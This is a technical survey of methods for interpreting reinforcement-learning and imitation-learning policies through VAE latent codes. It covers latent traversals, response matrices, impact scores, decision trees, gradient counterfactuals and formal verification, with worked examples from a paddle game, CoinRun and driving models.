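Traversals of a robot policy's latent code can contain jumps that the statistics above would not show. In *Zero-Shot Visual Generalization in Robot Manipulation*, Batra and Sukhatme (2025) trained a policy, ALDA-DP, by imitation, without a reward. On the real robot, it learned from 200 demonstrations in which a person steered the arm to pick up a red cube.

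The encoder turns each camera image into 20 numbers. Each dimension has its own codebook, a list of 20 values, and the model pulls the encoder's number z towards the closest entry. It gives every entry v a weight proportional to

exp(−β|z − v|)

and outputs the weighted average of the entries. Here β sets how sharply the model prefers the nearest entry, and has nothing to do with the β of a β-VAE. Take two neighbouring entries, 0.2 and 0.4, with β = 100. If the encoder outputs 0.28, the nearer entry gets 98% of the weight and the result is 0.204. The output stays close to 0.2 until the encoder's number approaches 0.3, then quickly switches to 0.4.

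The decoder and the policy are trained together, and both receive these adjusted values. The policy also receives the state of the robot's joints and gripper. It starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step to produce a short sequence of movements.

For the traversals, Batra and Sukhatme encoded frames from the demonstrations, varied one dimension from −1 to 1 and decoded the results. Most rows of images seemed to show a single change, such as the cube's position along one axis. In several rows, the change was abrupt. In one, the cube was either on the table or in the gripper, with no position in between.

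Batra and Sukhatme offer two hypotheses. The first is that the discrete codebook causes the jumps, because the decoder was trained only on the codebook's values. That may be part of the answer, but 20 values are enough to draw a cube at many heights. If they were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, neighbours would be only about 0.1 apart. The codebook explains why there are steps, but not why one of them is so large.

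Their second hypothesis is that imitation shapes the code. To choose a movement, the policy has to distinguish a cube that still needs picking up from one the gripper already holds, and the moments in between may matter less. Training the policy could then push the encoder to separate these two states and neglect the rest.

A third possibility is that the traversal itself causes the jump. It holds the other 19 dimensions fixed, and some of them presumably describe the arm. With the arm raised, a cube halfway between the table and the gripper would be floating in the air, which no demonstration shows. The demonstrations with the arm in that position show the cube only on the table or in the gripper, so the decoder may have to jump from one to the other.

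Removing the codebook would test the first explanation, and training the encoder and decoder without the policy would test the second. If the third is right, the jump should persist in both cases, but a traversal that raises the arm and the cube together should be smooth.

The codebook helps with inspection because the analyst knows which values the policy can receive and can decode those instead of evenly spaced ones. It also maps unfamiliar values to known ones, which Batra and Sukhatme credit for the policy's robustness to changes in lighting and background. But it maps each dimension separately, so the resulting combination of values may still be unfamiliar. Twenty dimensions with 20 values each allow about 10²⁶ combinations, and 200 demonstrations can contain only a tiny fraction of them.

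### Codes that the encoder never produces

An ordinary value in one dimension can therefore give a very unusual code. Suppose the ball and paddle positions in the paddle game have a correlation of 0.9, because the agent plays well, and the paddle is at −1.5 in the anchor frame. In frames with that paddle position, the ball's position has mean −1.35 and standard deviation 0.44, so it usually lies between about −2.2 and −0.5. Quantiles of the ball dimension alone would extend the traversal to 2, which is ordinary across all frames but more than seven standard deviations from the mean for this paddle position.

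The analyst could restrict the range to values that occur in the data when the other dimensions are near their values at the anchor. She would then see only frames in which the paddle is close to the ball, and learn little about what the policy does when it is farther away. Sometimes the purpose of the traversal is to go outside the data, and then she needs to know what a decoder returns for codes unlike those it was trained on.

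White warns that codes often have more dimensions than are needed to represent the data, which leaves dead zones that have probability under the prior but contain no encoded data. In *dp VAEs*, Bhalodia, Lee and Elhabian (2019) call such regions latent pockets. To find them, they drew codes from the prior and kept those with the lowest density under the aggregate posterior. They measured image quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which compares statistics of generated and real images. Lower distances are better. FactorVAE is a VAE with an extra penalty on dependence between dimensions.

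| Model | Digits, ordinary codes | Digits, pocket codes | Faces, ordinary codes | Faces, pocket codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 137.4 | 165.0 | 81.4 | 79.0 |
| β-VAE | 144.2 | 163.1 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| FactorVAE | 130.5 | 191.2 | 82.6 | 86.8 |

Pocket codes gave clearly worse digits but made little difference to faces. For the standard VAE, the measured mismatch between the prior and the aggregate posterior was 59.3 for faces and 1.26 for digits, so many of the "ordinary" face codes may also have come from regions without data, which could explain the small difference.

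A poor picture can alert the analyst to an unrealistic code, but a decoder can also produce clear pictures from such codes. Leeb and colleagues found this in VAEs with two latent dimensions, trained on digits and on pictures of clothing. When they decoded codes across the whole square from −4 to 4, even those at the edges, far from the encoded data, gave recognisable images, because the decoder had mapped the unfamiliar codes to familiar pictures. This is useful in a generative model, but it means an analyst can't use the quality of a picture to decide whether its code is realistic. The policy may respond to the same code in any way, since it was never trained to treat that code like a familiar one.

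Bhalodia and colleagues avoid the pockets by training an invertible network that maps the latent code to a second space, where the encoded data follow a normal distribution. Straight paths in the second space map back to curved paths in the latent code that bend around the pockets, which improved the images decoded along them. But a curved path changes several latent dimensions at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of one dimension on the policy.

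White precomputes a large set of encoded images and moves between close neighbours. An analyst who wants to keep the ordinary traversal could use such a set to check how far it strays from real codes. The check would measure the distance from each altered code to the nearest real one and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring frames.

### Decoding and encoding again

The method of Leeb and colleagues uses the encoder to check what the decoder did with a changed code. They write g for the decoder and f for the encoder's posterior mean, and define the latent response as

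h(z) = f(g(z)).

If z is a noisy sample from some frame's posterior, a good decoder removes the noise and reconstructs that frame, and the encoder then returns the posterior's mean. A value that remains after decoding and re-encoding therefore affected the picture. This relies on the decoder filtering out the noise and on the encoder working on decoded pictures, which it was not trained on. Large reconstruction errors make the encoder less reliable on these pictures.

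To measure how dimension j affects dimension k, they draw a code z from the prior, replace its j-th value with an independent draw, and compare the two responses:

M_jk² = ½ · E|h_k(z with the new j-th value) − h_k(z)|².

The paper's text describes drawing the new value from the aggregate posterior, but its formula uses the prior. The results agree only if the two distributions are similar.

The diagonal entry M_jj measures whether the encoder can detect a change to dimension j in the picture. It is near 0 for a collapsed dimension and 1 for a dimension that the encoder recovers perfectly. The value is 1 because the difference between two independent standard-normal draws has variance 2, which the factor of one half reduces to 1. An off-diagonal entry measures how much a change to one dimension moves another. Leeb and colleagues read the matrix as a graph of which dimensions affect which.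 Two dimensions that affect each other about equally may together encode one quantity, such as an angle, which a single number could represent only by jumping from 360 degrees back to 0.

The paddle game gives an example that can be worked out exactly. Suppose that in every training frame the paddle was directly under the ball, and that the encoder nevertheless has a dimension for each, perhaps because someone trained it on labels. The decoder has only practised drawing them together. Asked for a ball at b and a paddle at p, it draws both at the average position, so

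h(b, p) = ((b + p)/2, (b + p)/2).

If b changes from 0 to 1 while p stays at 0, the decoder draws both objects at 0.5, and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.5). Changing only the ball dimension therefore moves the response by 0.5 in both dimensions.

For the matrix, we replace b with an independent draw b̃, which changes each response by (b̃ − b)/2. The squared change averages 2/4 = 0.5. Half of that is 0.25, and the square root of 0.25 is 0.5. Replacing p gives the same values by symmetry.

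| | Response in b | Response in p |
|---|---|---|
| Change b | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Change p | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the decoder could place the two objects separately and the encoder read them correctly, the matrix would have 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

The example also shows how a picture can misrepresent what the policy received. Given the altered code (1, 0), the policy tanh(3(b − p)) moves the paddle right at 0.995 of full speed, but the picture shows the paddle exactly under the ball. An analyst comparing the two would conclude that the policy makes a gross error, when it responds correctly to a code that the decoder could not draw. She could tell from the off-diagonal 0.5 that something was wrong, but she would still have to check whether the decoder drew the wrong picture or the encoder misread a correct one.

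### Measuring disentanglement through the decoder

The response matrix is computed without labels, so it does not identify which factor each dimension encodes. When the true factors are known, Leeb and colleagues calculate a second matrix, M*. They take images that differ only in one factor, c, and draw the new value of dimension j from the codes of those images. The entry M*_cj measures how strongly dimension j responds, and should be near 0 if the dimension does not encode c.

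The causal disentanglement score divides each dimension's largest entry, summed over the dimensions, by the sum of all entries:

CDS = Σ_j max_c M*_cj / Σ_cj M*_cj.

In an example with two factors and two dimensions, the first dimension has entries of 0.9 for the ball and 0.1 for the paddle, and the second has 0.2 and 0.8. The score is (0.9 + 0.8)/2.0, or 0.85. The lowest possible score with two factors is 0.5, so rescaling to a range from 0 to 1 gives 0.7.

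The main tests involved no agent. They used 3D-Shapes, a set of computer-generated scenes with one object in a room. The comparison score, DCI-D, uses only the encoder. A classifier learns to predict the factors from the code, and the score is based on which dimensions the classifier relies on.

| β | CDS, 12 dimensions | DCI-D, 12 dimensions | CDS, 24 dimensions | DCI-D, 24 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
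| 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

Both scores rise with β, and DCI-D is always lower. Leeb and colleagues suggest that DCI-D wrongly penalises correlations that do not affect the decoder's images. The steady gap could also arise because the two scores' entries are computed differently, so the individual dimensions are better evidence than the gap.

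In the model with β = 4 and 24 dimensions, DCI-D linked dimension 4 to the object's size. The response matrix showed that changing dimension 20 also changed dimension 4, but not the reverse. Leeb and colleagues conclude that dimension 20 controls the size, and that dimension 4 correlates with size because it depends on dimension 20. "Controls" here refers to the size in the decoder's images, and doesn't mean that either dimension affects a policy.

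The same model encoded floor colour in dimensions 16 and 22 together, with one cluster for each of the ten colours. A traversal of either dimension alone follows a single line through the plane formed by the two and may pass through only a few of the colours. Someone looking at the resulting row of images could describe the dimension as switching between two floor colours and miss the other eight.

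A code can also score high when most of its dimensions have collapsed. On MPI3D Toy, a dataset of rendered scenes, a VAE with β = 8 had a perfect score of 1, while its DCI-D was 0.13. Collapse is probably the reason, since with β = 4 only two dimensions were still in use on that dataset. Collapsed dimensions add almost nothing to either sum in the formula, so if the remaining dimensions each respond to one factor, the score is 1 even if the code has lost all the other factors.

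Leeb and colleagues also use the difference h(z) − z to map where the encoded data lie, by calculating it over a two-dimensional grid of codes. Its length can be small both where the data are and at the boundaries between regions, so they check whether the differences around a point converge on it. In a test on points from a double helix, a straight path between two codes jumped from one strand to the other twice, whereas a path that followed the map stayed close to the data. With 3D-Shapes, the straight path produced blurred, unrealistic shadows halfway along.

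These maps are practical only for two dimensions at a time, and Leeb and colleagues note that they do not scale to the large codes of high-quality image generators. The analysis also assumes that the information lies roughly along the axes of the code. Most of their experiments used synthetic scenes, digits or clothing. They also tested VAEs on MPI3D Real, a set of camera images of a robot arm. The causal disentanglement score on those images did not rise steadily with β. It was 0.61, 0.69, 0.40 and 0.70 for β of 1, 2, 4 and 8, respectively.

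### What real scenes do to the code

A clean traversal shows how the decoder uses a dimension, but the encoder could still respond to other things in a real scene. Even re-encoding the decoded images would miss them, because this tests the encoder only on images the decoder can produce.

Suppose the designer adds a bright bonus object to the paddle game after training. The ball and paddle are both in the centre, but the encoder mistakes part of the bonus object on the right for the ball and outputs b = 0.8, so the policy moves the paddle right at 98% of full speed. The traversal of b is as clean as before and the response matrix is unchanged, because the decoder's images never include a bonus object.

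Something like this may have happened to ALDA-DP. In simulation, its performance collapsed almost completely when the table's colour changed. Batra and Sukhatme suspect that the encoder had not separated the table's colour from the cube's, because the two had not varied independently in training, so a new table colour changed how the code represented the cube. Randomising the table's colour during training reduced the problem. A traversal of the original model could not have revealed the problem, because the decoder had only ever drawn one table colour.

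To find such effects, the analyst has to change the scene itself. In a simulator, she can recolour the table, encode the frames from before and after, and list every latent dimension whose value changed. With a real robot, she can put a different cloth on the table and do the same.

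## Measuring how the policy's action responds to one dimension

The paddle game showed that a dimension can encode something the policy ignores, and that the policy response reveals the difference. If π(z) is the action for code z, the response to a change of size δ in dimension j is

R_j(z, δ) = π(z + δe_j) − π(z),

where e_j has a 1 in position j and 0 everywhere else. No decoder is involved. A response of zero means only that this change, from this anchor, made no difference to the action.

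Subtraction works when the action is a number, such as a steering angle. In a game, the policy usually gives a probability for each button, and the inspector should record these probabilities rather than the button the agent presses. If "left" has probability 0.51 and "right" has 0.49, moving 0.02 from left to right changes the preferred button, while a much larger drop in "left" from 0.99 to 0.60 does not. Counting changed moves, as in the concept overrides of the Go agent Prism, is therefore a coarse measure. The inspector should also add together the probabilities of buttons that have the same effect before comparing them. For example, one version of the platform game CoinRun has nine actions, three of which do nothing, so shifting probability among those three changes the policy's output without affecting the game.

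### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun also has a failure case that a test of policy response should catch. The agent runs and jumps past enemies and other hazards to reach a coin, which is its only reward. The coin is normally at the far right end of the level. Researchers trained agents this way and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the hazards competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin was always at the end during training, so the training levels could not distinguish the goal of reaching the coin from that of reaching the end.

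Earlier work traced an ordinary CoinRun agent's value estimate, or forecast of future reward, to parts of the image. The coin appeared to raise the estimate, yet this agent also ran past the coin when it was placed elsewhere. The value estimate is a separate output of the network that the agent does not use to choose its actions, so even a full explanation of the estimate would not show how the agent responds to coins.

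This test is hypothetical because these agents had no latent bottleneck. Suppose one latent dimension gives the coin's horizontal position relative to the agent. The inspector needs an anchor from which seeking the coin and seeking the end of the level can require different actions. When the coin is ahead on the right, both goals require running right. If the traversal moves the coin behind the agent, with a clear path to it, a coin-seeking agent should turn back and an end-seeking agent should keep going. If the probability of moving right stays at 0.95 in both cases, the code contains the coin's position, but the policy does not use it to choose a direction from this anchor.

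The encoder could spoil this test by representing the coin and the end wall in one dimension. The coin always stands near that wall in ordinary levels, so a large response to the dimension might be a response to the wall. The designer could avoid this by training the encoder, but not the policy, on levels with the coin in other places. Even when the test works, it can show that the agent does not steer by the coin, but not what the agent pursues instead. For example, an agent that runs right unless something blocks it might not respond to the end wall either.

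### A steering model with an automatic perturbation tool

Bairouk, Maras and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Latent Pathways*, recorded both the picture and the action for each dimension of a driving model. The model learned to imitate human driving, without reinforcement learning, from five hours of camera recordings and the driver's steering commands. A VAE encodes each colour image of 78 by 200 pixels as 32 latent dimensions. A neural circuit policy, which here is a recurrent network of 19 sparsely connected neurons, turns the codes into steering commands. The two parts train together on

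L = 0.1·L_recon + 0.001·L_KL + 0.066·L_pred.

L_recon is the squared pixel error summed over the image, L_KL is the penalty for departing from the prior, and L_pred is the squared steering error, with extra weight on sharp turns. The gradient of the steering error therefore reaches the encoder.

The automatic latent perturbation assistant shifts each latent dimension by two posterior standard deviations in each direction. It decodes both codes into images, subtracts the lower-value image from the higher-value one, and keeps the 10% of pixels with the highest values in the result. A segmentation model, which assigns pixels to object classes, then labels what changed. In the examples, different dimensions affected features such as road edges and vehicle outlines.

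The steering network receives the same altered codes. If y₋, y₀ and y₊ are its commands for the lowered, original and raised values, the dimension's impact score is

I = (|y₋ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₀| + |y₊ − y₋|)/3.

The VAE encoder had a higher error on held-out recordings than a convolutional network without a decoder. The table gives the average test errors from tenfold cross-validation. An LSTM is a standard recurrent network.

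| Steering network | Convolutional encoder | VAE |
|---|---|---|
| Neural circuit policy, 19 neurons | 3.22 | 4.67 |
| LSTM, 64 units | 3.17 | 4.70 |
| LSTM, 19 units | 3.38 | 6.75 |

The error was higher with all three steering networks, which suggests that the VAE is responsible. The comparison is imprecise, though, because the standard deviations are about as large as the averages and the convolutional results come from an earlier paper. The test also compares each command with the driver's at the same moment in a recording, which the model's output doesn't affect. A small error therefore can't carry the car off course, although it could on a road.

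Bairouk and colleagues then compared impact scores between the 10% of predictions with the largest errors and the 10% with the smallest. The scores ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 for the largest errors and from 0 to 0.5 for the smallest, and dimension 2 varied especially widely among the largest errors. They suggest that such dimensions indicate failure modes and could help select examples for retraining.

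Bends in the road could produce the same pattern. Steering commands are larger on a bend, so errors are probably larger too, and the network may respond more strongly to every dimension there. Comparing frames with similar steering angles would help separate the explanations. The impact score measures how far the command moves, but not whether it moves towards or away from the driver's command. To show that dimension 2 contributes to the errors, one would have to find a change to it that reduces them.

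### What the impact score and the labels measure

Although the impact score has three terms, it depends only on the largest and smallest responses. The distances between the pairs of any three numbers add up to twice the gap between the largest and the smallest, so the score is always two thirds of that gap, as these invented responses show.

| Response to the dimension | y₋ | y₀ | y₊ | Impact score |
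|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite turns when lowered and raised | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| A turn only when raised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| The same turn when lowered or raised | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

Raising the dimension has the same effect in every row, but the first row's score is twice the others'. The second and third rows have equal scores although they describe different behaviour. Reporting y₋ − y₀ and y₊ − y₀ separately, with their signs, would distinguish them.

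The step size can also put the dimensions in the wrong order. Suppose the paddle stays in the centre and the policy is

action = tanh(3b + 0.5c),

where b is the ball's position, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.1, and c is a collapsed dimension, whose posterior standard deviation is 1. From the anchor b = c = 0, the tool moves b by 0.2 and the action reaches ±0.537, for an impact score of 0.72. It moves c by 2, which gives actions of ±0.762 and a score of 1.02. The collapsed dimension comes out ahead. Yet if the policy receives posterior means, c is always 0 and never affects the action, while b moves the paddle at full speed in either direction over its ordinary range.

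A score based on posterior standard deviations shows how much the encoder's uncertainty about a frame could change the action, which matters if the policy receives samples. It is a poor guide to which properties of the scene the policy responds to.

The labels have a related problem. The tool always selects the tenth of the pixels that change most, however small the changes are, which is about 1,560 pixels in an image of 78 by 200. A collapsed dimension may therefore receive a label even if it changes each pixel by an invisible amount. The tool first divides the difference image by its maximum, but this does not change which pixels are in the top tenth. Bairouk and colleagues aimed, among other things, to make uninformative dimensions easier to detect. Requiring a minimum change in brightness or a minimum average KL penalty before labeling a dimension would serve that aim better.

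The tool also keeps the pixels with the highest signed differences, so it discards large negative changes. For example, if raising a dimension makes a dark car appear on a pale road, the car's pixels have the most negative differences. Taking absolute values before selecting pixels would fix this.

### Dimensions that act together

Changing one dimension at a time can hide how two dimensions interact. In the original paddle game, action = tanh(3(b − p)). With the ball in the centre, moving the paddle from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the action from about 0.91 to −0.91. With the ball at 2, the same move changes it only from 1.0000 to 0.9998, because the paddle is still far to the left of the ball. From the anchor b = 2 and p = 0, moving the ball by half a unit has just as little effect. An inspector who used only that anchor would think the policy ignored both dimensions, even though its action depends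 entirely on them.

Repeating the test from many anchors and averaging the absolute or squared responses solves this problem. Averaging signed responses could let them cancel. If a third dimension reversed the controls in half the frames, moving the ball to the right would raise the action in one half and lower it in the other, and the average signed response would be zero.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, a standard technique, measures how much of the action's variation comes from combinations of dimensions. If the paddle always moves at full speed, the action is 1 when the ball is to its right and −1 when the ball is to its left. If b and p are also independent standard normals, the action has mean 0 and variance 1. The average action for a given b is 2Φ(b) − 1, where Φ(b) is the probability that the paddle is to the left of b. This average has a variance of 1/3 across all frames,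 so b alone accounts for 1/3 of the action's variance. Likewise, p alone accounts for 1/3. The remaining 1/3 depends on the combination of b and p, so neither average curve can show it.

Changing the code gives a different total. If the inspector replaces b with an independent draw and keeps p, the action reverses a third of the time. Each reversal is a change of 2, so half the average squared change is ½ × 4 × 1/3 = 2/3. This is the third due to the ball alone plus the third it shares with the paddle. Leeb and colleagues' response matrix uses the same kind of average, but with re-encoded values instead of actions. The division into thirds requires the dimensions to be independent, which they would not be in recordings of a good player.

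#### A tree with conditional rules

These averages show how much an interaction matters but not what the rule is. A decision tree can represent the rule, because each split applies only to the cases sent to it by the splits above. In *Learning Tree Interpretation from Object Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues fitted such a tree to trained game-playing agents. Their method, RAMi, leaves the agent unchanged. It separates each frame into objects, such as the bird and the pillars in Flappy Bird, and encodes each object in its own latent dimensions.

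The tree predicts the agent's advantage for an action, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much more reward the agent expects from that action than from the state in general. One branch of the Flappy Bird tree applies when the action is "down" and a dimension for the vertical distance between bird and pillar is at least 0.12. On that branch, the tree predicts an advantage of 0.23 if another dimension of the bird is at least 0.71. This second dimension could have a different effect, or none, on another branch.

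Ordinary tree-building methods choose each split by its immediate benefit, so they can miss splits that help only in combination. In the game with reversed controls, splitting on the ball's position would not improve the prediction until the tree had also split on the state of the controls. RAMi simulates further splits before choosing one, and penalises large trees. The table compares RAMi with a standard regression tree built from the pixels and actions. Variance reduction measures how much the tree narrows the spread of the advantages, and higher is better.

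| Game | Leaves, pixel tree | Leaves, RAMi | Variance reduction, pixel tree | Variance reduction, RAMi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flappy Bird | 1,007 | 62 | 0.0851 | 0.0853 |
| Space Invaders | 705 | 76 | 0.0496 | 0.0537 |
| Assault | 642 | 83 | 0.0479 | 0.0753 |

RAMi matched or exceeded the pixel tree with far fewer leaves, although another pixel tree with 1,144 leaves reached 0.0959 in Flappy Bird. These are absolute reductions, so they rank the trees but don't show what proportion of the variation each one explains.

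Liu and colleagues also set the distance dimension to 0 in every code, decoded the results into frames and ran the agent on them. The tree's prediction for the path above fell from 0.23 to 0.11. This test is better evidence about the agent than the tree's splits, because the agent itself evaluated the altered frames, though any decoding errors would also have affected the result.

They interpret the splits as causal because independent latent dimensions have no common cause. But their prior makes the dimensions independent only for a given action and reward, and a skilled player's behaviour can correlate the objects it responds to. The encoder also receives the action and reward, so a dimension could encode what the agent did as well as what was on the screen. Finally, the tree explains value estimates, and an agent that chooses actions with a separate policy, like the CoinRun agents, may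 act on something else.

#### Moving several dimensions at once

An inspector can also follow the gradient, which gives the direction in the code that changes an output fastest. For the paddle policy, this direction moves the ball right and the paddle left by equal amounts, which shows that the gap between them matters. The slope depends on the starting point, however. With respect to b, it is 3 when the ball is directly above the paddle but only about 0.00007 when b = 2 and p = 0, so a search from there would begin very slowly.

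Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use gradients to find altered scenes in which an agent should behave differently. They train a VAE on recordings of a finished agent to reconstruct its observations and to predict three quantities from the code:

- value, the agent's estimate of future reward;
- confidence, which is high when the policy concentrates its probability on few actions;
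- riskiness, the margin between the highest- and lowest-valued outcomes of an action.

For example, to find what would make a scene riskier, the method moves the scene's code in the direction that raises predicted riskiness. It then adjusts the code towards scenes that change little when the VAE encodes and decodes them again, which is meant to keep the scene plausible. The method repeats both steps until the prediction has changed by the required amount or it reaches the limit of 1,000 steps.

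In a StarCraft II scenario, the gradient method made the required change in 97% of 600 queries. Its scenes differed from the originals by an average score of 83, compared with 1,746 for the nearest recorded scenes that had the required outcome. When the VAE was trained only to reconstruct observations, and the predictors for the three quantities were added afterwards, the success rate fell to 81% and the number of anomalous scenes rose from 46 to 107. The plausibility adjustment made almost no difference to this method, lowering the number of anomalous scenes only from 48 to 46.

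"Success" here means that the predicted quantity changed. Yeh and colleagues did not test the predictions by giving the new scenes to the agent, so an error in the predictor could produce a convincing scene that the agent would not respond to as expected. None of the three predicted quantities is the agent's action. An inspector with access to the policy could use the action probabilities as the target and then run the agent on the decoded scene, but she would still have to work out which of the many changes in the scene mattered.

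### Checking every code in a region

Sampling more anchors still leaves the codes between them untested. Formal verification instead bounds the action over a whole region of codes. Suppose the ball is anywhere from 0.5 to 1 and the paddle anywhere from −1 to 0. The gap b − p is then between 0.5 and 2, so the action is between 0.905 and 1, and the paddle moves right for every code in the region. If both objects can be anywhere from 0 to 1, the gap ranges from −1 to 1 and the paddle may move either way. Verification tools for neural networks propagate bounds like these through each layer.

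Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to two steering networks that had learned from a simulator's autopilot, again without reinforcement learning. A VAE compresses each image of 80 by 64 pixels to eight latent dimensions. The researchers group the codes by steering command and enclose each group in its convex hull, the smallest region that contains all of them and every straight line between them. They then enlarge the region slightly. For verification, they connect the decoder D to the steering network F:

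H(z) = F(D(z)).

The verification tool checks whether every code in a region produces a command in the range for its group. Two of the five requirements concern only the direction of the turn, and the other three set narrower limits. Both networks met all five, and each check took less than a second.

The researchers also trained VAEs on images with altered brightness. With changes of up to 20%, NvidiaNet's output no longer stayed between 0.1 and 0.4 throughout the region for such commands. The other network, ResNet18, met every requirement with changes of up to 40% but failed two at 50%, including one about the direction of the turn. Verifying the direction requirements took 3.2 to 5.0 seconds on the images themselves and about 0.4 to 0.6 seconds on the latent code.

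A convex hull can give a code the wrong label. Suppose a car should drive straight on when an obstacle is far to the left or far to the right, and the code has one dimension for the obstacle's position. The hull for "drive straight on" contains every code between those two cases, including codes with the obstacle directly ahead, so a network that drove into the obstacle would pass the check. Parameshwaran and Wang argue that every code in a hull decodes to an image that belongs with the same group of commands, but correct corners don't guarantee this.

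Their regions group codes by action and do not show which dimension matters. To study one dimension, an inspector could let it vary over its full range while restricting the others to small intervals around an anchor. The result would cover every combination of values in that region, including interactions that a single traversal would miss.

### When the decoder and the policy use different information

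An inspector usually names a dimension by its effect on the picture and judges its importance by its effect on the action, but these effects may come from different information. In the earlier hidden-channel example, the signal was too faint for the decoder to use. Sending samples to the policy would mask that faint signal with noise, but joint training could still create a clear signal that the decoder does not use.

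In the driving model of Bairouk and colleagues, this would add little to the loss. The 2.30 nats calculated earlier for a dimension with σ = 0.1 would add only 0.0023, and reducing the weighted steering error by 0.035 would offset that even if the picture did not improve. The perturbation tool would then label the dimension by any faint side effect in the picture, such as a brighter road edge. Together with a high impact score, this label would suggest that the car steered by the road edge, when the policy might be using something the decoder did not draw.

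An inspector can detect the problem by re-encoding the decoded picture, as Leeb and colleagues do, and comparing the actions for the original and re-encoded codes. In the hidden-channel example, the action for a mean of 0.05 is 0.96. The decoded picture contains no ball, so if the encoder gives such a picture a mean of 0, the action after re-encoding is also 0. The large difference suggests that the picture has lost something the policy uses, although a difference can also arise because the encoder misreads decoded pictures. The inspector should repeat the comparison at each step of the traversal, since the actions can agree at the anchor but differ elsewhere.

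Parameshwaran and Wang similarly assume that replacing a camera image with its reconstruction changes the steering command by at most a small amount, and they aim for about 1% of the command's size. Their steering networks take images as input, so they cannot use information hidden in the latent code. However, the decoder may remove or distort something that a network would respond to in a real image. The verification would then still be correct for the decoded images but could be wrong for real ones.

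The connection is even weaker when a study fits a VAE to an agent's frames and treats the result as evidence about the agent's own network. In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) trained five CoinRun agents, some with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar states, and then trained a separate VAE with 32 latent dimensions on each agent's frames. Reconstructions were clear for two of the agents with the bonus and blurred for DQN, which learns the values of actions from the game's reward alone. Pandev takes the clear reconstructions as a sign of "strong internal state representations" and the blurred ones as a sign of underdeveloped or noisy encodings.

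The VAE receives none of the agent's internal activity. If two agents with different networks produced the same frames, they would give the same result, apart from randomness in the VAE's training. The reconstructions can therefore reflect where an agent went and how varied its frames were, but not how its network represented them. The clustering scores in the study have the same limitation because they come from the VAE's codes.

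A better comparison would be to show all five agents the same frames, record the activity in a hidden layer of each, and train a decoder to reconstruct the frames from that activity. If the coin appeared clearly in a reconstruction, the layer would contain information about the coin. To find out whether the agent uses that information, an inspector would still have to change the layer's activity and record the agent's action.

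## Following a changed dimension through later time steps

In a closed-loop intervention, the inspector changes a latent dimension while the agent or its world model keeps running, and records what follows. The agent's later behaviour can be quite different from its immediate response, because each action alters the scene and the encoder computes a new latent code from the next frame.

Suppose the ball in the paddle game falls straight down the centre, so the encoder returns b = 0 at every step. The paddle starts in the centre and moves 0.2 units per time step at full speed. If the inspector raises b to 1 for a single step, the action jumps from 0 to 0.995, almost the largest response possible, and the paddle moves 0.20 units to the right. The next frame still shows the ball in the centre, so the encoder returns b = 0 again and the policy brings the paddle back. After five steps the paddle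 is within 0.01 units of the centre, in time to catch the ball.

A tiny change in a policy's action can have a large effect if it is repeated over many time steps. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and makes ten steering decisions per second, and a latent change turns it by an extra 0.1 degrees. Without correction, a single extra turn puts the car 17 centimetres off course after five seconds, but an extra turn at every step puts it about 4.4 metres off course, more than the width of a typical lane. A policy would normally steer back, but it may fail to if the change also distorts the latent dimensions that show the drift.

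### Changing a dimension once, holding it, or simulating the consequences

Besides changing b once, the inspector could hold it at 1 at every step. She could also change it once inside a learned world model that predicts all later codes without new observations. The table gives the paddle's position in each case, assuming the world model predicts perfectly and keeps the ball where she put it.

| Steps after the change | b changed once | b held at 1 | b changed once in the world model |
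|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ball's position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Result | catch | miss | catch |

Changing b at a single time step tests whether the agent recovers from a momentary misreading, such as glare in one camera frame. Holding b at 1 shows what behaviour a constant value produces, and Yang and colleagues obtained the back-flip from Half-Cheetah this way. It also imitates a permanent fault in the encoder. Only the world model estimates what would happen if the ball really were further right, and that estimate is only as good as the model's predictions. The paddle follows the same path in the last two columns, so the actions alone would not show whether it caught the ball.

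Holding a dimension fixed when the agent controls it can produce behaviour that looks irrational. With the ball at 0.5 and p held at 0, the action stays at 0.905 wherever the paddle is, so the paddle passes the ball and runs to the edge of the screen. The policy is still choosing the action that would move the paddle towards the ball from p = 0, because p doesn't change when the paddle reaches the ball.

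When using a world model, the inspector must also decide where the later actions come from. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between simulated runs in which the policy chooses each action based on the current latent state and runs that replay a fixed sequence of actions. If she changes b and replays the original actions, any difference in the predicted future comes from the model's dynamics. If the policy chooses the actions, the difference also includes the agent's reaction.

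### Agents with memory

A recurrent agent can retain a change to its latent code after the next observation has corrected the code. If its memory halves the change at every step, about a thousandth of it remains after ten steps. If its memory multiplies the change by 1.1 at every step, the change grows to about 2.6 times its original size in ten steps, though the first action can be the same in both cases.

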